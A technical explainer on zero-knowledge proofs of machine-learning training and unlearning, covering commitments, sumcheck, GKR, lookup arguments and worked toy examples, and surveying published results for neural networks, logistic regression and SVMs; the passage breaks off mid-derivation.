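# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training and unlearning: what has been proved, and why large models may be out of reach

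## What does a zero-knowledge proof of training claim?

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model was produced by running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset. Whoever checks the proof sees neither the model nor the data. Cryptographers worked out in the 1980s how to prove a statement while revealing nothing except that it is true, but for decades the methods were far too slow for anything the size of a neural network. Since about 2023, research groups have applied them to training, beginning with very simple models.

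A developer announces a model and says what data and algorithm it used and how many passes the training took. The data may be medical records or licensed text, and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model) are worth money, so the developer will show neither. A customer or regulator then has to take the developer's word for how the model was trained. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the provider could ship a model made by hand, mix in data it had no right to use, or skip part of the training. Companies that sell fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a customer's data, could also cheat. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that such a service may leave out some of the customer's data or change the settings, and the customer sees only the result.

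*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that a model behind an online interface reveals only its answers, while a model with downloadable weights still leaves the training data, procedure and settings hidden. Even when a developer publishes everything, the traditional check is to repeat the training run, which few outsiders can afford.

Proofs of training would fill this gap, but so far they exist only for models much smaller than the largest. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof of training for a network with 10 million parameters, which took 15 minutes for each training step. For language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, researchers have proved single steps of a light form of fine-tuning, using roughly a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. None of the systems that Xia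 and colleagues tabulate covers training such a model from scratch. No theorem rules this out, but it would take too much computation, so much of the work from 2026 proves something narrower than the whole run. Proofs of unlearning, which show that a developer removed somebody's data from a model by an agreed procedure, exist at similarly modest scale, and they establish removal only to the extent that the procedure achieves it.

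### Training in a few lines

A model is a function with adjustable weights θ. The loss L measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss changes when that weight increases slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small batch B of examples, computes the gradient on it, and shifts each weight slightly against its slope.

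θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Each such update is called a step, and the learning rate η sets its size. Developers of large models use a more complex update that carries extra state from one step to the next, but it has the same basic form.

A model with a single weight w predicts y as w·x and trains on one record, x = 2 and y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to w is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6, which predicts 5.2 and cuts the error to 0.64. Proving this step in zero knowledge means convincing someone else that the new weight follows from the old weight and the record, without revealing any of the three.

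### Commitments

The developer first commits to the numbers it wants to keep secret. A commitment is a short fingerprint Com(m; r), computed from the data m and a random value r. Katz's *Introduction to (Zero-Knowledge) Proofs* gives the two properties it needs. It must be binding, so that the sender cannot later open one commitment to two different values, and hiding, so that the receiver cannot learn anything about the value from it. The random r is needed for hiding. Without it, anyone who suspected that the record was (2, 6) could compute the fingerprint of (2, 6) and compare.

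When the committed object is large, the owner can reveal only chosen parts of it, such as one entry of a weight matrix, together with evidence that each part matches the commitment.

### What the proof has to guarantee

The prover, here usually the developer, makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. The witness is all the private information that makes the statement true. In an example from the US standards institute NIST, the public statement is that a number N is a valid key for the RSA encryption system, and the witness is the pair of secret primes that multiply to N.

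A prover can prove that it has a witness without revealing it. In a classic example that Katz works through, the prover knows a closed route through a network that visits each point exactly once. Such routes can be extremely hard to find in a large network. In each round, the prover randomly relabels the points, writes out the table of which points connect to which, and commits to each entry separately. The verifier then tosses a coin. On heads, the prover opens the whole table and reveals the relabelling, so the verifier can check that the table describes the agreed network. On tails, the prover opens only the entries along the route, so the verifier sees a complete route but cannot translate it back to the original points.

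A prover with no route can prepare for heads or for tails, never for both, so each round catches it with probability one half. After 40 rounds its chance of surviving is below one in a trillion. The example is more general than it looks, because mathematicians can translate any statement with an efficiently checkable witness into a question about such routes. That includes statements about training. (Nobody would do it this way in practice; the translation would be hopelessly large.)

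Cryptographers want four properties from a system that proves training.

*Completeness* means that if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol with a valid witness, the verifier accepts with probability 1.

*Soundness* means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 2^−λ, whatever the prover does. The parties choose the security setting λ, which in the route protocol is the number of rounds. Many practical systems are "arguments", which give a slightly weaker guarantee. Convincing proofs of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing power (Thaler, 2022, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Most writers on AI call both kinds proofs.

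Proofs of training need a stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness, under which the prover must hold a dataset that matches the commitment. If a commitment hides its contents perfectly, it is compatible with every possible dataset, so proving only that a matching dataset exists would be useless. Formally, an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, must be able to obtain a valid witness from any prover that convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability. In the route protocol, the extractor would rewind the prover to just before the coin toss and collect its answers to both heads and tails, which together reveal the route.

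*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more. Nitulescu's *zk-SNARKs* gives an everyday example. Somebody who has drawn a card from a full deck can prove that it is red by laying out all the black cards that remain, without revealing which red card it is. Formally, zero knowledge requires that an efficient simulator without the witness can produce transcripts that no efficient test can tell apart from real ones. In the route protocol, a person who knew each coin toss in advance could fake the whole conversation without knowing a route, so the conversation cannot contain information about the route.

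*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines *succinctness* to mean that the size of the proof and the time to verify it grow more slowly than the computation being proved. In the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, the proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of training steps or the size of the dataset.

A SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, puts most of this into a single message that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. A SNARK with zero knowledge added is called a zk-SNARK. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often say "ZK" when they mean a short proof that may hide nothing.

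None of the four properties puts a useful limit on the prover's work. A system can meet all of them and still need a thousand times as much computation as it certifies, and this overhead is the problem for large models.

### The statement, written out

Cryptographers define what a proof establishes by writing a relation, a list of conditions tying public values to private ones. For ensembles of decision trees, Melissaris and colleagues need three conditions: one public fingerprint is a commitment to the private model, another is a commitment to the private dataset, and the model equals the output of the training algorithm on that dataset. For n steps of gradient descent, the relation looks like this.

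The commitments d, c₀ and cₙ, the number of steps n, and the algorithm are public. The algorithm includes the model's architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the rule for picking batches.

**Private:** the dataset D; the weights θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ; the random values ρ, r₀ and rₙ; every value computed along the way.

**Conditions:**

- d = Com(D; ρ), c₀ = Com(θ₀; r₀) and cₙ = Com(θₙ; rₙ);
- for every t from 0 to n − 1, Bₜ is the batch that the rule picks from D, and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ).

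In the toy case, the verifier holds fingerprints of the record (2, 6), the starting weight 1 and the updated weight 2.6, along with the update rule and n = 1. The record and weights stay private, as do the intermediate values, which are the error of −4 and the slope of −16. For a real network, intermediate values are by far the largest part of the witness, and a proof must account for all of them.

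Systems differ in what they make public. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one that publishes digests of the starting state, the final state, the data and a usage policy, but hides the examples, the gradients and the optimizer's state. It can also hide which records went into which batch.

Proof systems use a version of the training algorithm that works in scaled whole numbers. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the compiler, so the same run on two machines can end in slightly different weights. A verifier would then have no single correct answer to check against. Melissaris and colleagues found that their whole-number version came within 1% of the accuracy of the standard one. That is reassuring for decision trees, but the whole-number version is still a different program from the one most developers run.

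### Training, inference and unlearning

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) separates three claims that people often confuse, according to the stage of a model's life each one concerns. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a private model.

An applicant whom the bank has turned down may want to know that the score came from the bank's official model. This is a claim about inference, that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this output. A regulator may ask whether the model was trained on the approved loan records, which is a claim about training and the one in the relation above. A former customer who has asked for deletion wants to know that the current model no longer depends on her file. This is a claim about unlearning, which concerns a change from one committed version of the model to another,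 and it is hard to define what "no longer depends" should mean.

None of these proofs implies the others. A proof of inference is just as valid if the model was trained on stolen data, and a proof of training doesn't show whether the bank uses that model. Linking the proofs requires them to refer to the same commitment, so that the fingerprint from the training proof is the one used in the inference proof. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked every step from raw data to final output.

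The paper by Liang and colleagues adds to the confusion because it has "proof of training" in its title, yet the relation its system proves contains no training steps. The system proves that a committed model reaches a stated score on test sequences that an auditor picks after the commitment. That may be what an auditor wants to know, but a model could pass regardless of how it was produced.

### What the statement leaves out

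A zero-knowledge proof of training covers a computation that someone has encoded as a relation. Xia and colleagues note that a valid proof certifies that this relation holds, and that it certifies the training only if the relation actually ties together the model, the data and the procedure.

The most obvious gap is that a commitment fixes a dataset but doesn't show that the data is authentic. A bank could invent ten thousand flattering repayment histories, commit to them, train on them faithfully and produce a valid proof. As in earlier work on proofs of training, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the dataset is authentic and excludes from its threat model a provider who can choose or forge it. Someone else, such as a registry that signs the records, has to authenticate the data. A training proof also doesn't show that something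 is absent from the dataset. To show that it contains no copyrighted books, for example, Melissaris and colleagues would combine the training proof with a further proof about the committed data.

The starting weights θ₀ also matter. If the relation only commits to θ₀, a developer could train on forbidden data, commit to the result as θ₀, and then prove a valid training run from there. Requiring θ₀ to be generated from a public random seed prevents this when a model is trained from scratch. It does not help with fine-tuning, where θ₀ is an existing model and the proof covers only the later training.

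Mistakes in the relation itself can be worse, because they can let false statements pass verification. Proof systems compute with remainders, so numbers wrap around. For example, 60 + 60 is 19 modulo 101, so a sum that should fail the test "at most 50" passes it. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover can trigger such overflows to make a wrongly trained model look valid. Their protocol adds range checks to prevent this, and they report soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference.

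Zero knowledge protects the training data from whoever reads the proof, but the proof doesn't stop a trained model from leaking, in its ordinary answers, examples it may have memorized.

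## How is one training step turned into a proof?

The update rule for a training step is one line of algebra, but computing the gradient takes many operations. The prover breaks the step into simpler operations, mostly matrix products, proves that each was computed correctly, and shows that the output of each operation is the input to the next.

A network with six weights is small enough to follow all the way through. It takes two numbers as input, feeds them to two hidden units, and combines those into one prediction. The batch has two records, which form the rows of a matrix X. (A semicolon separates the rows.)

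- Records X = [0.6 0.2; 0.3 0.6], with targets Y = [0.6; 0.2]
- Hidden weights W = [0.5 −0.7; 0.4 0.8]
- Output weights v = [0.6; 0.8]

In the forward pass, the network multiplies X by W to get the hidden values Z. The ReLU function then replaces every negative entry of Z with zero to give the activations A, and the network multiplies A by v to get the predictions P. The backward pass starts from the errors and works back through the same layers to find the gradient. The update then uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

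### Whole numbers in a finite field

Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The usual example is the integers modulo a prime, here 101, where −3 equals 98. Fields are useful here because two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so two that match at a random point are very likely the same. Fields used in practice are much larger. Xia and colleagues give sizes of about 256 bits for proof systems built on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits for some recent ones.

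A finite field has no decimals, so the prover first applies fixed-point quantization, multiplying every number by a scale factor and rounding. With a scale factor of 10, 0.6 becomes 6 and −0.7 becomes −7, which is 94 in the field of integers modulo 101.

Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale factor twice. At a scale of 10, 0.6 and 0.5 are stored as 6 and 5, and their product, 30, would mean 3.0 instead of 0.30. The prover therefore has to divide each product by 10. Without that division, the numbers would gain an extra factor of 10 at every layer until they wrapped round.

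The top-left entry of X·W is 6×5 + 2×4 = 38, which has to be divided by 10 and rounded. The prover supplies the rounded answer, 4, and the remainder, −2, and the verifier checks that 38 = 10×4 − 2. Dividing inside the field, modulo 101, would give 24 instead, because 10 × 24 = 240 leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by 101.

That equation alone doesn't prove that the quotient is correct, because every quotient has some remainder that fits. A prover who wanted the answer to be 7 could offer 38 = 10×7 − 32. The proof therefore includes a range check, which shows that the remainder lies between −5 and 4. A prover could still offer the quotient 14 with remainder −1, because 10×14 − 1 = 139, which equals 38 modulo 101. The proof must also limit the quotient, here to the range from −4 to 5. Together, the two limits allow 100 consecutive integers, fewer than the 101 elements of the field, so only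 one pair of quotient and remainder fits. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) imposes both kinds of limit on hidden values and on gradients.

With these rules and a learning rate of 1, the whole step looks like this. All entries are scaled integers. The loss is half the squared error, so its slope with respect to each prediction is the error.

| Quantity | Formula | Raw product | After rescaling |
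|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden values Z | X·W | [38 −26; 39 27] | [4 −3; 4 3] |
| Activations A | ReLU of Z | | [4 0; 4 3] |
| Predictions P | A·v | [24; 48] | [2; 5] |
| Errors E | P − Y | | [−4; 3] |
| Gradient for A | E·vᵀ | [−24 −32; 18 24] | [−2 −3; 2 2] |
| Gradient for Z | zero wherever Z is negative | | [−2 0; 2 2] |
| Gradient for W | Xᵀ·(gradient for Z) | [−6 6; 8 12] | [−1 1; 1 1] |
| Gradient for v | Aᵀ·E | [−4; 9] | [0; 1] |
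| New W | W − gradient | | [6 −8; 3 7] |
| New v | v − gradient | | [6; 7] |

A scale of 10 is very crude. In exact arithmetic the gradient for W is about [−0.09 0.06; 0.05 0.12], and the table rounds all four entries to ±0.1. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, every update would round to zero and the weights would never change. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, identify this as a reason that training needs finer arithmetic than inference. They also found that image classifiers lost up to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark when they rounded down instead of to the nearest integer.

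### Proving a matrix product

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in the table. A verifier who had the matrices could check X·W = Z with little computation by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, a method Freivalds published in 1979. But the matrices are secret, and for a large model they are also too big to send. The sumcheck protocol avoids both problems by reducing a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point.

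The first move is to treat a matrix as a function. Number the rows and columns from 0, and define

X̃(r, s) = (1−r)(1−s)·6 + (1−r)s·2 + r(1−s)·3 + rs·6.

When r and s are 0 or 1, this formula gives the entries of X, but it is also defined for every other pair of field elements. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of X. The extensions of two different matrices differ at almost every point, so comparing the extensions at one random point is nearly as reliable as comparing the matrices entry by entry.

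Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and the extensions obey the same rule:

Z̃(r, c) = X̃(r, 0)·W̃(0, c) + X̃(r, 1)·W̃(1, c).

After the prover has committed to X, W and the raw product Z, the verifier draws two random challenges, say r = 3 and c = 2. The extension of Z at (3, 2) is 2·38 − 4·(−26) − 3·39 + 6·27 = 225, which is 23 modulo 101. The prover must now show that the two-term sum on the right also equals 23.

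In the sum, a position takes the values 0 and 1. The prover replaces it with a variable t, which gives X̃(3, t) = −3 + 17t and W̃(t, 2) = −19 + 31t, and sends their product, reduced modulo 101:

g(t) = 57 − 12t + 22t².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 57 + 67 = 124, which is 23 modulo 101, as claimed. It then draws a third challenge, t = 5, and computes g(5) = 547, which is 42 modulo 101. If g is correct, X̃(3, 5)·W̃(5, 2) must also be 42. The prover supplies the two values, 82 and 35, with evidence that they match the commitments to X and W. Their product is 2,870, which is 42 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

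Suppose instead that the prover had committed to a Z whose bottom-right entry is 28 rather than the correct 27. The extension of Z at (3, 2) is then 29. The correct g adds up to 23, so the prover has to invent another polynomial that adds up to 29, such as 57 − 12t + 28t². At t = 5 this polynomial gives 91, but the committed X and W still give 42, so the verifier rejects.

The cheating prover could have escaped detection by luck in two ways. The wrong entry changes the extension of Z by r × c, which is 0 if either challenge is 0, and two different quadratics can agree at up to two values of t. Together these give the prover about a 4% chance of success in this tiny field. Liang and colleagues use a much larger field, in which they put the error of their longest sumcheck below 2^−248.

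The prover has to commit before it learns the challenges. If it knew in advance that they would be 3 and 2, it could raise the bottom-left entry of Z by 2 and the bottom-right entry by 1, and the two changes would cancel. A non-interactive proof has no verifier to draw the challenges, so the prover derives them by hashing everything it has sent so far, including the commitments.

Sumcheck takes one round for a 2×2 matrix product because the sum has two terms. For an n×n product, the sum has n terms, each labeled by a binary number with log₂ n digits. Each round replaces one digit with a random field element, which halves the number of terms, and the verifier checks that each new polynomial is consistent with the last. A 1,024×1,024 product therefore takes ten rounds.

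The prover does little extra work compared with the multiplication. It combines the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other, which takes time proportional to the number of entries, and then makes passes over lists that halve in length each time. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives the prover's total time as T(n) + O(n²), where T(n) is the time any ordinary algorithm takes to multiply the matrices. In the course slides *Lecture 5*, multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 2.17 seconds, and proving the result adds 0.03 seconds and 264 bytes of communication.

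An overhead of about 1% is far below the thousandfold overhead of real proofs of fine-tuning. The timings behind the 1% figure leave out commitments, hiding, rescaling and activation functions, and they start from a multiplication already done in the field. Graphics chips normally multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while a field element may have 256 bits.

### ReLU, softmax and division

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, and a finite field has no order. Modulo 101, for example, 98 can stand for −3 only because the prover and verifier agree to read it that way.

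One solution is a lookup argument, which proves that every input-output pair in the computation appears in a fixed public table. For the toy network, the table needs ten rows, (−4, 0), (−3, 0) and so on up to (5, 5). The four pairs in the forward pass are (4, 4), (−3, 0), (4, 4) and (3, 3).

To check all four at once, the verifier draws a random number, say 10, and both parties squash each pair into a single number, the input plus ten times the output. The pairs become 44, −3, 44 and 33. Liang and colleagues then use an identity between sums of fractions. For a random β, the sum over the pairs used must equal the sum over the table rows, with each row counted as often as it occurs:

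1/(β+44) + 1/(β−3) + 1/(β+44) + 1/(β+33) = 2/(β+44) + 1/(β−3) + 1/(β+33).

A false pair such as (−3, 3) would squash to 27 and add 1/(β+27) on the left. No row of the table squashes to 27, so no term on the right could cancel it, and the two sides would differ for almost every β. Both sides are sums, so the prover can prove them with sumcheck.

The same argument performs range checks, using a table that lists the allowed numbers. Each additional bit of precision doubles the size of that table, which makes proving slower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the effect for one training step of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, on a single image. Proving took 47.5 seconds at a scale factor of 2^12, 87.8 seconds at 2^13, 167 seconds at 2^14 and 328.3 seconds at 2^15.

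Bit decomposition is the alternative to a table. The prover writes each number in binary and proves that every digit b satisfies b·(b − 1) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1. In four-bit signed form, −3 is 1 + 4 − 8, and the bit in front of the −8 is 1 exactly when the number is negative. If that sign bit is B, ReLU becomes plain multiplication, A = (1 − B) × Z. The digits also serve as a range check, because four of them cannot represent anything outside −8 to 7. (The field has to be big enough for the wider range, which rules out 101 in the toy network.)

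Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Rounding to whole numbers can make this division inaccurate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example with two scores whose exponentials are 0.5 and 1, so the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. At a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing directly gives 0 and 1, which represent 0.000 and 0.001. Dividing the sum by 1,000 first rounds it to 2 and gives 250 and 500, which are both a quarter too low. They instead multiply the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

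They also subtract the largest score from all the others to keep the exponentials within range, so they must prove that a number c is the maximum of a and b. The equation (c − a)(c − b) = 0 forces c to equal one of the two, and range checks on c − a and c − b force it to be at least as large as both.

The exponential in softmax needs a lookup, and a single table covering every possible score would be enormous. Liang and colleagues split each score into digits and give each digit its own small table. Since e^−347 is e^−300 × e^−40 × e^−7, three tables of ten rows can replace one table of a thousand. Softmax still took 56–64% of the proving time for a single forward pass when they measured models with about a billion parameters.

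Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write the whole step into a large grid of field elements instead of combining sumcheck with lookups. They impose three kinds of rule on the grid: two cells must be equal, a group of cells must appear in a table, or the cells of a row must satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, rounded division takes one equation and a few range checks.

### The backward pass

The backward pass needs very few new proof techniques. The table of the toy step has three matrix products after the errors: E·vᵀ, Xᵀ times the gradient for Z, and Aᵀ·E. Each multiplies the errors or gradients by the transpose of a matrix the forward pass already used. Transposing adds no work, because the extension of Xᵀ is the extension of X with its two coordinates swapped, so the prover can reuse the same commitment. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues similarly note that the backward pass of a convolution,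 the sliding filter of image networks, is again a convolution.

ReLU does add one requirement, which is that the proof must use the same sign bits in the forward and backward passes, as Sun and colleagues do. ReLU's slope is 1 where the input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so the gradient must be 0 wherever the forward pass zeroed an entry. In the toy step, one hidden value is −3, so the gradient of −3 in the same position becomes 0. If the prover could choose new signs for the backward pass, it could keep that gradient, and the top-right weight of W would then move up to −6 instead of down to −8.

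*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) splits the proof in the same way for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. It uses sumcheck for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and lookups for softmax and for tanh, an S-shaped activation function.

### Linking the operations

The proofs of the separate operations must also be linked, because otherwise the prover could use one Z as the output of the matrix product and a different Z as the input to ReLU. The GKR method, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, prevents this by working backwards from the output. The verifier starts with a claim about the final result at a random point. Each sumcheck turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only claims about the inputs remain.

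A training step outputs the new weights, which equal the old weights minus the gradient. A claim about the new weights therefore splits into a claim about the old weights and one about the gradient. The claim about the gradient reduces to a claim about the errors, then the predictions, then the activations, and finally the data.

Suppose the chain has reached the raw predictions, 24 and 48, and the verifier's random row is 3. The claim is that −2·24 + 3·48 = 96. One round of sumcheck on A·v, again with the challenge t = 5, reduces this to two claims: the extension of v is 16 at 5, and the extension of A is 29 at (3, 5). The prover has committed to the weights v, so it can prove the claim about v against that commitment.

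The proof next works backward through ReLU, starting from the claim about A. The claim is that a weighted sum of A's four entries, 8·4 − 10·0 − 12·4 + 15·3, equals 29. Each entry of A is the rescaled hidden value times (1 − its sign bit). A two-round sumcheck over the four terms ends with claims about the rescaled hidden values and the sign bits at one new point. Undoing the rescaling needs no sumcheck, because the raw value is the remainder plus ten times the rescaled value. The result is a claim about the raw Z, where the sumcheck for X·W begins.

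The chain has branches. W, for example, appears in both the forward pass and the update, so the verifier may end up with claims about it at several points. Another short exchange merges these into one claim at a new random point.

In basic GKR, the prover doesn't have to commit to the intermediate layers, because each sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it. Thaler writes that a naive GKR prover takes time that grows with the cube of the number of operations, S. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, and Thaler later reduced it to S for circuits with a regular structure. His prover was less than ten times slower than an ordinary program that evaluates the same circuit.

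Networks with ReLU or softmax don't fit the basic form, because the prover has to supply extra values, such as remainders and sign bits, and commit to them. Sun and colleagues use these commitments to fix the values on both sides of every ReLU, so the proofs for different layers can run in any order. Abbaszadeh and colleagues use a GKR-style proof for each training step and then combine the proofs of successive steps.

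### Commitments and the witness

Sumcheck reduces a claim to a smaller one but cannot complete the proof by itself. To finish, the verifier needs the value of a secret table at a random point, which it can get only through a commitment to that table. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a GKR protocol for language models, the verifier accepts a value for the weights only if it matches commitments that the prover registered beforehand.

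Many of these systems use Pedersen commitments. The parties agree on public elements g₁, g₂ and h of a mathematical group in which raising an element to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result is infeasible. The commitment to a row (a, b) is g₁^a · g₂^b · h^ρ, where ρ is a random number that hides the row. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their rows.

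This property lets the verifier check the value W̃(5, 2) = 35 from the sumcheck. That value is the result of mixing the rows of W with weights 1 − 5 = −4 and 5, and then the columns with weights −1 and 2. The verifier raises the commitments to the rows (5, −7) and (4, 8) to the powers −4 and 5 and multiplies them, which yields a commitment to the mixed row (0, 68). Applying the column weights to this row gives 136, which is 35 modulo 101. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the prover keeps the mixed row secret and gives a short additional proof that it leads to 35. The polynomials in the sumcheck also depend on secret values, so the prover masks each one with random numbers.

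The weight update then adds almost no work. Dividing the commitment to W by the commitment to its rescaled gradient gives a commitment to the new W, without any further proof. The verifier can start the next step from that commitment, which links the steps together.

Creating the commitments takes the most work, because the witness is much larger than the model. For six weights and two records, the toy step involves 80 numbers, counting the data, the old and new weights, every raw product, quotient and remainder, the sign bits, the activations and the gradients. The number of activations also grows in proportion to the batch size, since every record has its own. Bit decomposition adds more values, and if the prover splits the hidden value and its gradient into 32 bits each, every ReLU adds 64 committed bits per record.

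GKR reduces the number of tables that need a commitment, but the prover still has to compute the whole witness in the field, and a Pedersen commitment requires a group operation for every nonzero committed entry. Hash-based commitments, which encode the data and build a tree of hashes over it, also take a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single table of 2^28 values (about 268 million) and prove one claim about it. For one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, they report that the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and that the work fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

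## What has been proved for logistic regression, support vector machines and other simple models?

The first complete proofs of training were for models much simpler than neural networks. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get z, and converts z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the model gives a record x the probability p and the true outcome is y (1 for yes, 0 for no), that record contributes (p − y)·x to the gradient.

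A support vector machine (SVM) also computes a weighted total z, but it uses only the sign of z to choose between two classes, +1 and −1. Training adjusts the weights to bring z to at least 1 for records in class +1 and to −1 or below for records in class −1. A record that falls short adds 1 − y·z to the loss and −y·x to the gradient, where y is its class and x its input values. The other records add nothing to either.

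Logistic regression and support vector machines suit proofs because each training step takes little computation. With 1,024 inputs, either model has about a thousand weights. A step uses one matrix product to compute each record's weighted sum, a single sigmoid or comparison per record, and a second matrix product to compute the gradient. There are no hidden layers to commit to. The loss is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. If the developer adds a small penalty on large weights, a standard practice called regularization, each dataset has exactly one best set of weights.

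### Replaying every step

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) built the first practical proof of training for logistic regression. It is a full proof, covering every step of gradient descent on small batches. They tested it on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, a total of 4 gigabytes of data.

Their protocol uses MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover simulates several people computing together on pieces of a secret. For example, the prover could split a weight of 13 into the random pieces 40, 55 and 19, which add up to 114, or 13 modulo 101. Three simulated people take one piece each and work through the computation, exchanging messages. The prover commits to a record of everything each person did. The verifier then chooses one record to stay sealed, and the prover opens the other two. Two pieces reveal nothing about the weight,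 but a prover who faked the computation must have faked something in at least one record, and goes undetected only if the verifier leaves that record sealed. Repeating the protocol makes the chance of this negligible.

The trick takes the prover little computation but produces long proofs, so Garg and colleagues combined it with SNARK techniques to shorten them. They also let the prover read the data as a stream, which keeps memory use low. The protocol has three phases. The first is offline and needs neither the data nor the model. The second depends only on the data and takes the prover about an hour. The third is online, also involves the model, and takes the prover under 10 minutes and the verifier under half a minute. The whole proof is smaller than 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the dataset.

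In 2026, Liang and colleagues listed this system at 3,690 seconds to commit, 600 seconds to prove, 30 seconds to verify and 350 megabytes of proof. They describe the figures in their text as a rerun on their own hardware, but the caption attributes them to the original paper. The caption is almost certainly right, so this isn't an independent replication. The last three figures match the round limits that Garg and colleagues gave, and 3,690 seconds is their time for the data phase. The "commit" label is also misleading, because Liang and colleagues define it as the time to commit to a model's weights. Nearly all of the 3,690 seconds was spent on a dataset with 268 million entries, while the model has only about a thousand.

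Two limits of the original result matter more. The proof certifies a rougher model than the textbook one, because it replaces the sigmoid with three straight lines: 0 below −0.5, 1 above 0.5, and z + 0.5 in between. At z = 0.5 this gives a probability of 1, where the true sigmoid gives 0.62. The cost also grows with the length of training. In 2025, Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, estimated from the published benchmarks that 1,000 passes over 262,144 records with 128 features would take the prover about 145 hours. (Shamsabadi and colleagues have also proved a differentially private form of logistic regression, which adds noise to protect individuals.)

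### Checking a sample of the steps

The earliest result for SVMs, *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019), is a probabilistic check for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model and want to know that the company did the work it billed for. The company produces SNARKs only for iterations that the protocol selects at random. The system also handles linear and logistic regression, small neural networks, decision trees and a clustering method.

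How much this guarantees depends on how the company cheats. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and the customer checks 50 of them. A company that skipped a tenth of the steps would escape detection with probability of about 0.9^50, or one in 200. A company that tampered with a single step would escape 95% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a company that skips many steps than one that inserts a single poisoned update. *VeriML* lets the customer choose how many steps to check, but certainty requires checking all of them. A 2023 survey, *Zero-knowledge Proof Meets Machine Learning in Verifiability*, classes schemes that check only a proportion of the process as partially verifiable.

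*Achieving Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Support Vector Machine Training in the Cloud* uses two cloud servers that compute on encrypted data and attach tags to their results so that the customer can check them. This protects a customer who outsources training, but it doesn't give a developer a proof to show to outsiders.

Tan and colleagues have the strongest result for SVMs. They check the whole dataset without sampling, but the statement they prove differs from the usual one in zero-knowledge proofs of training.

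### Proving that the model is near the best one

Since a convex problem has one best answer, Tan and colleagues prove that the committed model is close to it, regardless of how the developer trained the model. They call a model w "ε-vicinal" if its distance from the best model w* is at most ε. Nobody knows w* exactly, but the gradient at w gives an upper bound on the distance.

The argument needs a loss that is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as sharply as a certain parabola. If m measures that minimum curvature, then for any two models u and w,

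L(u) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(u − w) + (m/2)·‖u − w‖².

Apply this once from w to w*, and once from w* to w. The gradient at the best model is zero, so the two inequalities are

L(w*) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(w* − w) + (m/2)·‖w − w*‖²

L(w) ≥ L(w*) + (m/2)·‖w − w*‖².

Adding them cancels the losses and leaves m·‖w − w*‖² ≤ ∇L(w)·(w − w*). The right-hand side is at most ‖∇L(w)‖·‖w − w*‖, and dividing both sides by m·‖w − w*‖ gives

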